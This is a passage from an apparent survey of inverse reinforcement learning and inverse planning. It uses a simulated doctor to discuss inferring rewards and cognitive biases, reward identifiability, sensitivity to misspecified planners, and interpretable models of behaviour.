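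$$\pi(a\mid b) = \frac{\tilde\pi(a)\,\exp\big(Q(b,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'}\tilde\pi(a')\,\exp\big(Q(b,a')/\alpha\big)}.$$

If two actions differ in value by 2 and the default gives each a probability of one half, the agent chooses the better action with probability $1/(1+e^{-2/\alpha})$, which is 0.98 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 0.55 when $\alpha$ is 10. Compared with choosing at random, choosing the better action 98% of the time gains about 0.96 in value and has a divergence of 0.60 from the default. The penalty for this divergence is 0.30 at $\alpha = 0.5$, well below the gain, but it would be 6.0 at $\alpha = 10$, so the agent then stays close to the default.

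The same $\alpha$ can matter a lot for one decision and hardly at all for another. After two positive tests, the ideal doctor values another test at about 3.2, declaring "ill" at about 2.9 and declaring "healthy" at about −29. With those values and an even default, a doctor with $\alpha = 0.5$ would declare "ill" too early roughly a third of the time but would almost never declare "healthy".

Optimism works in a less obvious way. The agent chooses its picture of the world, as well as its actions, to maximise the total, and only the price $\beta$ stops it from believing whatever is most encouraging. The probability it gives to a possible model of the world is proportional to the neutral probability times $\exp(K/\beta)$, where $K$ is how good its prospects would be if that model were true. Suppose the doctor starts by finding accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% equally plausible for her test, and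 each step up improves her prospects by 2. With $\beta$ at 1.25, she relies on the 80% figure about four times in five. With $\beta$ at 1,000, she treats the three almost equally. Her optimism is about the test and has nothing to do with expecting her patients to be healthy. (A negative $\beta$ gives a pessimist, who leans towards the least encouraging model.)

A doctor with a high $\eta$ reads each result correctly, but the model penalises her for changing her beliefs, so she makes a diagnosis on less evidence. Jarrett and colleagues connect this trait with base-rate neglect and confirmation bias. The connection with base-rate neglect seems weak to me, because people who make that error weigh the evidence wrongly, whereas this doctor weighs it correctly but stops gathering it too soon.

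The formula for $\alpha$ has a rival interpretation. Rawat and Rust show that economists working on dynamic discrete choice reach the same exponential rule from a different starting point. Their agent always takes the best action given everything it can see, but the researcher sees only part of that information, so the choices look random to the researcher. If the unseen part follows a particular bell-like distribution, the choice probabilities have exactly the form above. A high $\alpha$ might therefore mean that the doctor is inflexible, or that she responds to something the chart doesn't record, such as a patient's pallor. The hospital would want to know which before sending her for training, but her test orders alone may not show it.

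### Two doctors who diagnose too early

Jarrett and colleagues tested their method on simulated doctors in the diagnosis problem, using 1,000 simulated cases. They fixed the reward at its usual values and inferred the penalty weights. They first simulated doctors with an $\alpha$ of 0.00001, 0.5 and 10, and the method recovered the three levels.

In another comparison, two doctors both tend to declare "ill" after two positive tests, when they should wait for three. One is over-optimistic ($\beta = 1.25$) and thinks the results are more informative than they are. The other has neutral beliefs but low adaptivity ($\eta = 75$), so she stops on too little evidence. Jarrett and colleagues first applied inverse reinforcement learning to both doctors and reported the result as the ratio of the reward for a wrong diagnosis to the reward for a correct one.

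| Simulated doctor | True ratio | Ratio inferred by inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimistic | −3.60 | −2.70 ± 0.31 |
| Needs too little evidence | −3.60 | −2.60 ± 0.29 |

These ratios correspond to penalties of 27 and 26, which are mild enough to justify stopping at a lead of two. But the explanation was wrong for both doctors and practically the same for each. When Jarrett and colleagues inferred $\beta$ and $\eta$ instead, the estimates distinguished the two doctors.

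This is a fairly easy test, because the simulated doctors followed the same equations that the method later fitted, and the reward was clamped to the one they were maximising. Success shows that the two limits affect behaviour differently and that the algorithm can estimate both from this much data. The test is worth doing because a method that failed it would not work on real doctors. But it can't show that real doctors have these limits, or what the estimates would mean if they don't.

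The two simulated doctors must also have behaved differently, since otherwise no method could have told them apart by their actions. They must have differed in finer details, such as how often each declared a diagnosis at a particular point, and those details depend on the exact form of the equations. Real doctors might diagnose early for the same two reasons without differing in the same details.

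One could easily run the reverse experiment by simulating a perfectly rational doctor whose penalty really is 26, fixing the penalty at 36 in the richer model, and inferring $\beta$ and $\eta$. That model would have to explain her early diagnoses by optimism or low adaptivity. Inverse reinforcement learning would recover her true penalty, because each method does well when the values it fixes are correct.

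Jarrett and colleagues partly answer this. They claim only that a clinician behaves *as if* she had these parameters, not that the parameters describe what happens in her head. On that reading, a model from the wrong family can still give a useful summary. But they also say the simulation separates two "distinct underlying reasons" for the same behaviour, and an as-if summary doesn't establish why someone behaves as they do.

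Comparing the model's predictions with real actions tests whether the summary is close to the behaviour. On real records of dementia diagnosis, the model predicted doctors' actions about as well as cloned policies did. Its precision-recall score was 0.77, against 0.79 to 0.81 for the cloned policies (higher is better), and the difference was not statistically significant. This makes it less likely that the projection has lost something important, although several different sets of limits could pass the same test.

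Another response is to assume less about the form of the model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers problems where an agent must decide when to stop, as the doctor does. Its method looks for rewards that satisfy a set of linear conditions, and the investigator doesn't need to know how reliable the agent's observations are.

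### What a driver fails to notice

Optimism and adaptivity are only two of the limits that an investigator might put into $\theta_{\text{desc}}$. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer what a driver tends to overlook. They also clamp the reward. Their driver notices only some of the objects on the road, then drives as well as possible as though the others weren't there. The probability of noticing a set of objects $C$ in situation $s$ is

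$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\big(V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + H_\lambda(s,C)\big).$$

$V(s,\pi_C)$ is how well the driver will actually do after noticing only the objects in $C$, and $|C|$ is the number of those objects, each of which adds a penalty of 1 for keeping it in mind. $H_\lambda$ accounts for the driver's habits. For example, a negative weight $\lambda$ for ice describes someone from a warm place who has never learned to look for it. Since nobody observes what the driver noticed, the method sums the probability of the recorded driving over every possible $C$ and picks the weights that make the total largest.

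Banerjee and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid world with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but the weight for parked cars much less well. Hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and ends the trip, which gives drivers such a strong reason to notice parked cars that a habit of ignoring them barely changes how they drive. This is a problem for using these models for safety, because the habits with the worst potential consequences may be the hardest to detect.

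In one test, inverse reinforcement learning could not even reproduce the behaviour of a driver who overlooks ice, although it was given the true reward and could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the discount factor and the randomness of the actions. The real driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted one mostly crossed the first, drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal.

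So the wrong assumption did more damage here than it did with the two doctors, where a milder penalty could at least explain the early diagnoses. But part of the failure comes from the short list of bonuses. Rawat and Rust point out that using the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities as the reward always reproduces those probabilities exactly. A reward with a separate number for every position and move could therefore have matched how often the driver made each move from each position, but it would have explained nothing, because it would only restate those frequencies as rewards.

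For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. They recovered the habits of 215 drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each, split into 80 short drives. The surrounding cars followed the paths of real ones, but the drivers under study were again simulated, using the same family of models used to infer their habits. Banerjee and colleagues say that testing on human behaviour is an important next step.

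### Making the search affordable

With all these methods, the computer tests how well a candidate $\theta$ fits by working out what an agent with that $\theta$ would do. This means solving the agent's whole decision problem again for each of thousands of candidates. That is easy for the diagnosis problem, which has only two states, but the computation needed grows quickly with richer tasks. For years, this led researchers to favour models that were easy to solve, whether or not people resembled them.

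*Amortised* methods do most of the work once, in advance. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, study tasks such as throwing a bean bag at a target. The thrower gets a noisy impression $m$ of the true distance $s$, combines it with prior expectations, and aims at a distance $a$. The throw lands at $r$, which differs from $a$ because muscles are imprecise. The best aim is

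$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{p(s\mid m)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{p(r\mid a)}\big[\ell(r,s)\big]\Big],$$

where $\ell(r,s)$ is the cost of landing at $r$ when the target is at $s$. For most cost functions, no formula gives the answer.

Straub and colleagues train a small neural network to choose the thrower's aim. During training, the network receives random impressions and random settings of the thrower's expectations, costs and imprecision, and is adjusted to lower the expected cost of its aim. This requires no solved examples and took 10 minutes. The trained network then replaces the planner, which lets a standard statistical algorithm draw 20,000 plausible settings for a typical data set of 60 throws in 10 seconds. In a case where an exact formula exists, the network recovered the true settings of 100 simulated people as accurately as the formula did.

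*Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) goes a step further with CogFormerV2, a network that replaces the inference as well. It takes in a data set and returns a probability distribution over the parameters. It handles models in which noisy evidence builds up to a threshold, much as the doctor's lead does, and which predict both what people choose and how long they take. The researcher decides which parameters to fix and which to infer, and can change that decision without retraining the network. After one day of training on a single graphics processor, it covers more than 14.6 billion such combinations. Its error is slightly larger than that of networks trained for one model each, for example 0.054 instead of 0.046 on a standard measure for one family of models.

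This makes it much easier to check whether a conclusion depends on what the investigator held fixed, but also easier to keep changing the model until it gives a pleasing answer. Speed doesn't make a model right. Huang and colleagues distinguish between inferring a model's parameters accurately and having an adequate model. On human data, their model still got some response times wrong, by 110 milliseconds on average, in a task where people judged whether statements were true.

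### Choosing a task that reveals the difference

Faster inference also makes it practical to test which explanations a given experiment can separate. Straub and colleagues found that a person's expectations and dislikes can be hard to tell apart, much like the doctor's beliefs and her penalty. Someone whose throws fall short may expect targets to be close, or may particularly dislike overshooting. The method was less accurate when it had to infer both the expectation and the dislike of overshooting than when Straub and colleagues fixed one of them at its true value.

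The proposed remedy is to make the target harder to see in some trials. People rely more on their expectations when they see poorly, but their dislike of overshooting stays the same, so the two explanations predict different changes in behaviour. In simulations where expectations were similarly hard to distinguish from an aversion to effort, 45 trials at each of two levels of visibility gave better estimates than 90 trials at either level alone.

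The problem remains in data from people. Straub and colleagues inferred very different expectations for one person who had to produce a given force, depending on the cost function they assumed. But for a person who threw bean bags, the inferred expectation was close to 2.15 metres, the average distance of the targets, under a range of cost functions.

The hospital could use the same method when it buys its more accurate test. Once the doctor knows the new test's accuracy, she will still wait for a lead of two if she overrated the old test, but she will declare after a single result if her own penalty is 26. A few weeks of new records might therefore separate these two explanations, which the old records could not do.

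Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, use a calculation to choose the task for inferring whether an agent plans one, two or three steps ahead. Their simulated agents pay to uncover numbers in a branching tree and then pick a path through it. For each tree, Dubey and colleagues compute the *expected information gain*, the average amount by which the data should reduce uncertainty about the agent.

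In a tree with two levels, agents with different planning depths behaved alike, and the method identified the right depth a third of the time, no better than guessing. With five levels and five runs per data set, it was right every time. With six levels, the expected information gain was higher but the success rate fell to two thirds, so the best tree depends on what the experimenter wants to optimise. When Dubey and colleagues also inferred how much the agents could remember, the best tree depended on the agent as well. They suggest choosing each new task based on what the previous ones revealed, but they have not yet tried this.

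## Can behaviour alone reveal what an agent wants?

A well-chosen task can separate two explanations only if they predict different actions in some situation. Some accounts of what the doctor wants predict the same actions for every possible patient, so the hospital cannot choose between them however many records it collects. Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, even when the investigator knows exactly how she plans. The investigator usually doesn't know this, so far stranger accounts can also fit her behaviour. In practice, most investigators assume a roughly correct model of her planning, so they also need to know how much harm the errors in that model do.

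### Many rewards, one policy

Suppose the doctor plans perfectly and waits for a lead of three. The least informative reward that fits her behaviour is zero for every action in every state, which makes every policy equally good, including hers. Multiplying her reward by ten, to give −10, 100 and −360, also leaves her behaviour unchanged. An investigator can rule out the zero reward by assuming that she is slightly noisy, since a noisy agent with that reward would act at random.

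*Potential-based shaping* produces a less obvious family of rewards. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and replace $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole run these terms cancel, except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

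The doctor example can show this with just two states, case open and case closed. Let the potential be 100 while the case is open and 0 once she has closed it with a diagnosis. With her discount factor of 0.95, a test now earns −1 + (0.95 × 100) − 100 = −6.

| Event | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| She orders a test | −1 | −6 |
| She makes a correct diagnosis | 10 | −90 |
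| She makes a wrong diagnosis | −36 | −136 |

Although a doctor with the second reward seems to dread every diagnosis, even a correct one, she would treat every patient exactly as the first doctor does, because her total is always 100 lower than the first doctor's. For one test followed by a correct diagnosis, the first doctor's total is 8.5 and hers is −91.5.

Moving reward between the possible results of one action also leaves behaviour unchanged, provided the average stays the same. At a lead of two, declaring "ill" earns the doctor 10 if right and −36 if wrong, or 2.9 on average. A colleague might instead earn 2.9 for declaring "ill" at a lead of two, 6.6 at a lead of three and 8.5 at a lead of four, whether or not he is right. He wants a large lead and doesn't care about the patient, but he and the doctor will make the same decisions as long as the test is right 70% of the time.

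Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this change redistribution. They proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment only if some combination of rescaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. A perfect planner's behaviour reveals less than this ranking, because it shows only which policy comes first. The doctor, for example, would wait for a lead of three under a range of penalties. A noisy agent's mistakes are more informative, because she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

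For agents who maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives every reward that fits a policy in a single formula:

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a\mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big].$$

Here $\nu_t(s)$ is the value of state $s$ to the agent at time $t$. The investigator can choose any values, provided they are zero at the final time, and the formula will still return a reward that explains the policy perfectly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour also does not determine the rewards for actions the agent never takes.

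### When the planner is unknown too

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an investigator who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, but not how she plans. A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ are *compatible* with her behaviour if the planner turns the reward into her observed policy $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The investigator has to find which compatible pair $(p, R)$ is the right one.

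Any reward is compatible with the policy $\pi$, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. At least four planner-reward pairs fit the behaviour of a doctor who waits for a lead of three.

| How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She chooses the best policy for her reward | Correct diagnoses (−1, 10, −36) |
| She chooses the worst policy for her reward | Wrong diagnoses (1, −10, 36) |
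| She waits for a lead of three, whatever she wants | Nothing (0 for everything) |
| She takes whatever action pays most immediately | To follow the rule (1 for each action it prescribes, 0 for any other) |

The anti-rational doctor in the second row wants to misdiagnose people but always chooses the worst policy for doing so. Watching her in new surroundings would not reveal what she wants. If the hospital bought a better test, she would again choose the worst policy for her reward, which is the best policy for a doctor who wants correct diagnoses.

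If a program meant to help her treated the second row as true and planned competently on her behalf, it would misdiagnose as many patients as it could. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that no cautious compromise avoids this problem, because whatever policy the helper follows, there is a possible reward under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose under any reward. They compare this to Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

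### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

Most people would dismiss the anti-rational doctor as a silly hypothesis, and scientists often reject such hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann examined whether a preference for simplicity works in this case. They measured the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps.

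1. A very short extra program turns any compatible pair into the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Another very short program turns the policy into the doctor with no goal, or the one who wants to follow the rule. So these two pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. Two minus signs turn any pair $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ treats every reward as its negative. So every pair has a mirror image of about the same complexity.
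4. The pair that people would find reasonable is more complex than the policy, because it must also specify how far each action was a mistake.

The first three steps hold for any language in which operations like "negate" and "pick the largest" are short. Some condition like this is necessary, since somebody could invent a language in which a single 0 encodes the right pair. The condition is mild, because ordinary programming languages meet it.

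Step 4 is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that describing people's biases means specifying many exact sizes, that people disagree with each other and with their earlier selves about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple recipe despite a very long search. This is good evidence that the policy alone doesn't determine what people want, but it shows little about how much extra information is needed. If people disagreed only about which of eight easily stated standards of rationality to use, three bits would be enough to choose one.

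Step 4 probably also fails for some agents. The shortest description of a chess program's moves may well be a search procedure and a reward for winning. If so, the right pair is about as simple as the policy, and the "fixed rule" of the supposedly goalless chess player contains the same search procedure and reward.

However, the main conclusion does not depend on step 4. If the right pair is as simple as its rivals, simplicity still gives no reason to choose it, and by step 3 its mirror image is about as simple too. Even a small difference in simplicity could matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit. If the minus signs took ten bits, the odds against the mirror image would be about 1,000 to 1. But in another language the right pair could be the one that needs ten extra bits, and no observation of behaviour would change the odds,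 because both pairs predict the same actions. An investigator's confidence would therefore depend on the choice of language instead of anything the doctor did.

Armstrong and Mindermann considered other measures of complexity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the pairs in which one is trivial, but allows others that split the complexity between the two.

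They conclude that investigators need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone cannot supply. People judge each other's goals every day and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Even the weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the anti-rational doctor, but not the doctor who wants to follow the rule. The values that an investigator holds fixed in an inverse planner are often normative assumptions.

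### A planner that is nearly right

The usual assumption is that people are rational apart from some random noise. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans apply this assumption to the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. She does it on the last possible day. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, because waiting gains nothing.

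One explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an agent gives the immediate future much more weight than anything later. Suppose doing the work is worth $-1$ to Alice that day, finishing it is worth 2.5 a day later, and she divides any value $t$ days away by $1+t$. Working today is then worth $-1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25$, while working tomorrow looks slightly better, at $-1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33$. The comparison is the same every morning, so she puts off the work until the last day, when the only alternative is to give up.

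Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to the choices of Alice, who put off a task for days before doing it. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random errors. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the task, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model could explain her whole record only as random error. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care about the task.

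In another of their examples, somebody does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would push it below 99%. An investigator who compared scores would then choose the wrong goal. The mistake becomes obvious when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the wrong model predicts that the person will ignore it.

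Even the details of an agent's work may not reveal its goal, because the model that best predicts behaviour may not have the right structure. Steinhardt and Evans take the opposing view seriously, but point out that language models based on word sequences had predicted text better than models based on grammatical trees, although linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure.

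These examples involve substantial errors about the planner, but small errors can matter too. Suppose the investigator assumes a discount factor of 0.95 but the doctor's is really 0.90. With a factor of 0.95, the shaped reward of −6, −90 and −136 still fits her behaviour. With 0.90, testing for ever loses only 60 in total, while a correct diagnosis loses 90, so the best policy under this reward is never to diagnose anybody. Smaller errors need a larger potential to have the same effect. If the real factor is 0.949, a potential of 10,000 is enough.

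In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that none of the standard planner models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, or if the investigator is slightly wrong about how actions change the world. This was worse than Skalse and Abate had expected in 2023, when they supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a similar ranking.

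A small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred goal when the reward is close to zero, because both the reward and its negative then lead to nearly random behaviour. Requiring rewards to have a certain size doesn't help, because a large shaping term can supply the size without affecting behaviour. However, an investigator who uses the usual exponential rule can misjudge how noisy the agent is and still recover the right ranking.

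All these results concern the worst case. They show that a badly wrong reward can fit the data, but not that an algorithm is likely to choose it. If the hospital already knows that the doctor's reward is −1 for a test and 10 for a correct diagnosis, it only has to infer the penalty for a wrong diagnosis. Any potential other than zero would change the two known numbers, so shaping can no longer lead the hospital to a wrong reward. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their results, provided that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

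Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too found a bad worst case, in which a person's behaviour differs from the model only very close to the recorded actions and the inferred reward is still far off. They considered such a coincidence unlikely, and found conditions under which it cannot happen. If $\theta^*$ contains the numbers that define the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, then

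$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one. Halving the error in the planner therefore halves the bound on the squared error in the reward.

The result requires that only one reward fits the data best. It also requires *strong log-concavity*, which means that as the reward numbers change, the logarithm of each action's probability must rise to a single peak and then fall, with a curvature of at least $c$. This rules out an action that becomes less likely and then more likely again as a reward number increases. Hong and colleagues found that the condition can fail even in a simple grid, when going up is the best move for low and high values of the reward but not for those in between.

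Their experiments support the hopeful view. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and the algorithm had to infer the pad's position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. Hong and colleagues cloned their behaviour and mixed the clone into a model of a near-optimal player. The estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as they increased the clone's share of the mixture.

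But this improvement was unusually favourable, because every step moved the model directly towards the behaviour it had to explain. A psychologist who corrects one bias in a model may leave another that the first had been cancelling out. Each experiment also inferred only one number, which leaves little room for shaping.

Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems, several rewards tie for the best fit to the data. They also object to using squared error to measure how much two rewards differ. Multiplying a reward by ten produces a large error without changing what the agent wants, while the error between a tiny reward and its negative is small even though they represent opposite goals.

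The constants also matter. Hong and colleagues bound how much a wrong discount factor can change the policy. With three actions, rewards of up to 36, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, their bound on the divergence is 720. But if the assumed policy gives every action a probability of at least 1%, the divergence cannot exceed 4.6 anyway. So although the error grows only linearly, the guarantee is useless for a problem like the doctor's.

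I think the two groups disagree less than it seems. Skalse and Abate's worst cases arise mostly because many rewards fit one policy, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that only one does. An investigator therefore has good reason to improve the planner after narrowing down the reward, but may gain nothing from doing so before then.

### What can narrow down the reward

Rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another. With the test that is right 95% of the time, the doctor declares at a lead of two, while the colleague who wants a thick file waits for a lead of four, because he can now build up his file with fewer setbacks. A better test will not reveal a shaped reward, but a change in the discount factor can. If the doctor's discount factor reflects a 5% chance that the process ends, the hospital could raise that chance to 10%. A doctor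 whose reward really was −6, −90 and −136 would then go on testing forever.

The choice of environments can matter more than their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids that have the same features in different layouts. A learner taught in the first grid recovers a reward that works in both, but a learner taught only in the second may recover one that fails in the first, even with unlimited data.

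Even observing an agent in new situations does not always reveal what it wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about his health. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in many situations, but most people who know something about addiction would still doubt it.

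Investigators can also restrict the form of the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition under which behaviour determines, up to a constant, a reward that depends only on the state. The condition concerns how actions move the agent between states, so an investigator can check it in advance. *Efficient Reward Identification* instead looks for rewards that are mostly zero or have a simple underlying structure. If tests carry no penalty for the doctor, this approach would favour 0, 10 and −36 over the shaped version, −5, −90 and −136, which would be right only if her real reward contains zeros.

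Another approach is to model people's biases. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data but ran into significant practical difficulties. Known biases are easier to use. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns AI systems trained on people's judgments, cites evidence that explicitly modelling a person's irrationality can make her reward easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. This can happen because different rewards can lead a biased person to make different mistakes, while a perfect planner would act the same way under each reward.

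*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies confirmation bias in people who use an AI system that adapts to them. This bias permanently distorts how the user's beliefs respond to evidence, unlike a learner's early mistakes, which fade with practice. Watching for longer therefore doesn't reveal the user's preferences. In the paper's model, an adaptive system that would normally make fewer mistakes over time can keep making them at a constant rate. The system can solve this problem by presenting a block of choices with zero reward. Preferences can't affect these choices, so any remaining pattern must come from the bias. The proof covers biases that depend on the user's beliefs, and it requires a system that can intervene as well as watch.

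Evidence about an agent's internal workings can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has an excellent hand and stays in, although her opponent is betting as if his were better. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and expect to lose because he seems confident. If she were a computer program, an investigator could read her code to see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from his behaviour. But the investigator would still have to establish that a variable called "card estimate" really is an estimate of the cards, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

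### Wrong explanations and wrong actions

An explanation of what an agent wants fails if the inferred reward is ambiguous or mistaken. If the hospital concludes that the doctor dreads correct diagnoses, or that Alice doesn't care about her paper, it is wrong about them even if it predicts everything they do. A program that only has to act, as in apprenticeship learning, can often use the same reward safely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also makes this point.

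Google Maps is a large-scale example. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. As long as new trips resemble the old ones, nobody has to decide whether those parameters describe what drivers want.

When conditions change, even rescaling a reward can change behaviour. Suppose the doctor behaves the same way whether her reward is −1, 10 and −36 or −10, 100 and −360, and the hospital then starts charging her 5 for each test. With the first reward, she will now declare after a single result. With the second, the charge is small by comparison, and she will wait for a lead of two.

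Economists face this problem whenever they predict the effect of a new tax. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had long been so high and varied so little that past behaviour gave no direct evidence of how people would respond to a lower one. The researchers inferred people's preferences and used them to simulate the car market under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. This prediction depends on having inferred the right preferences, which would not be necessary just to reproduce existing behaviour.

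Giving the inferred reward to a better planner than the person observed also counts as a new condition, which is why Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, emphasises modelling people's mistakes. If an assistant watched Alice for six days, assumed she was rational and planned perfectly for the reward it had inferred, it would abandon her paper, whereas a copy of Alice would at least finish it on the ninth day.

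## What makes a model of behaviour interpretable?

Suppose the hospital has a neural network that reproduces everything the doctor does. Its thousands of weights encode her policy, but neither she nor an auditor could find it in them. A descriptive model has to be *interpretable*, meaning that people can understand it, and researchers disagree about what that requires.

### Several properties under one name

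Lipton warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that writers use "interpretability" to mean several different things. He mainly distinguishes *transparency*, which concerns how a model works, from *post-hoc explanation*, which concerns what else people can learn from a model, even an opaque one. A transparent model can be *simulatable*, meaning that a person can take in the whole model and work out its answer by hand. It can also be *decomposable*, meaning that each part, such as a weight or a threshold, makes sense by itself. Lipton also describes *algorithmic transparency*, which concerns the procedure that trained the model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined, and uses "algorithmic transparency" differently, to mean an open calculation from input to output.

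Whether people can read a model depends on more than its form. A doctor can easily apply the rule "declare as soon as one kind of result leads by two" by hand. But a decision tree that looks at the test results one at a time has 1,024 unfinished branches after 20 tests under this rule, because each of the ten pairs of results can cancel out in two ways. The tree becomes tiny if it can branch on the lead directly. People usually consider decision trees more readable than neural networks, but *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites Lipton's point that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network.

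In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) tested how much this choice of terms matters. They fitted decision trees to simulated vehicles on tracks with junctions, and let the program choose from 308 features, such as the distance to the next junction. Even the smallest trees they evaluated predicted over 90% of the vehicles' actions. A tree restricted to plausible features that left out the junctions was less accurate, and it could not drive safely when they put it in control. They used the number of leaves and features as a rough measure of readability, which is easy to compute but does not measure whether a tree uses the right terms.

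### What a model of the doctor needs

Hüyük and colleagues set three requirements for explaining decisions like the doctor's. One is that the model must be transparent by design, which excludes a black box with an explanation added afterwards. An added explanation is a second, simpler model, and it may not match the black box everywhere. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that most available methods produce explanations that are at best reliable near one case and misleading about the model as a whole. An auditor who relied on such an explanation of a clone would have to consider both how the explanation might differ from the clone and how the clone might differ from the doctor.

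The model also has to handle partial observability, because the doctor combines results over time, and it has to learn from records alone, because a hospital cannot let a half-trained program treat patients.

Two further requirements are common in this research. The model should have few parameters, and its readers should understand what they mean. Doctors already think in terms of disease stages, so they can dispute a model that uses those stages. The model should also explain behaviour at the right level. If a patient complains about a third round of tests, the auditor needs to know why the doctor ordered that round, and a summary of the doctor's general goals may not help. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI*, a good answer to a "why" question is contrastive, so the auditor should learn why the doctor tested again instead of making a diagnosis.

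Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use past cases to explain individual actions. Their program estimates each treatment's outcome as a weighted average of the outcomes in similar cases, recommends the treatment with the best estimate and shows the cases it used. The doctor can use these cases to decide whether to accept the recommendation. But the program is prescriptive, and the cases don't explain why any doctor chose a particular treatment.

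### Memory against transparency

These requirements conflict. If the doctor responded only to the current situation, a clone could be a simple table of situations and actions. If her actions also depend on the past, the table needs a row for every history, and the number of histories doubles with each test. A *recurrent neural network* avoids this by condensing the history into a list of numbers that it updates at every step. The network that Hüyük and colleagues used for comparison has a memory unit of size 64 and more than 16,000 weights, none of which corresponds to a named concept.

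A belief is a much more readable kind of memory, because it is a single number and the doctor can say whether it sounds right. But a model built on beliefs assumes that she reasons this way. If she actually follows a rule of thumb about the last three results, the model can only approximate that rule.

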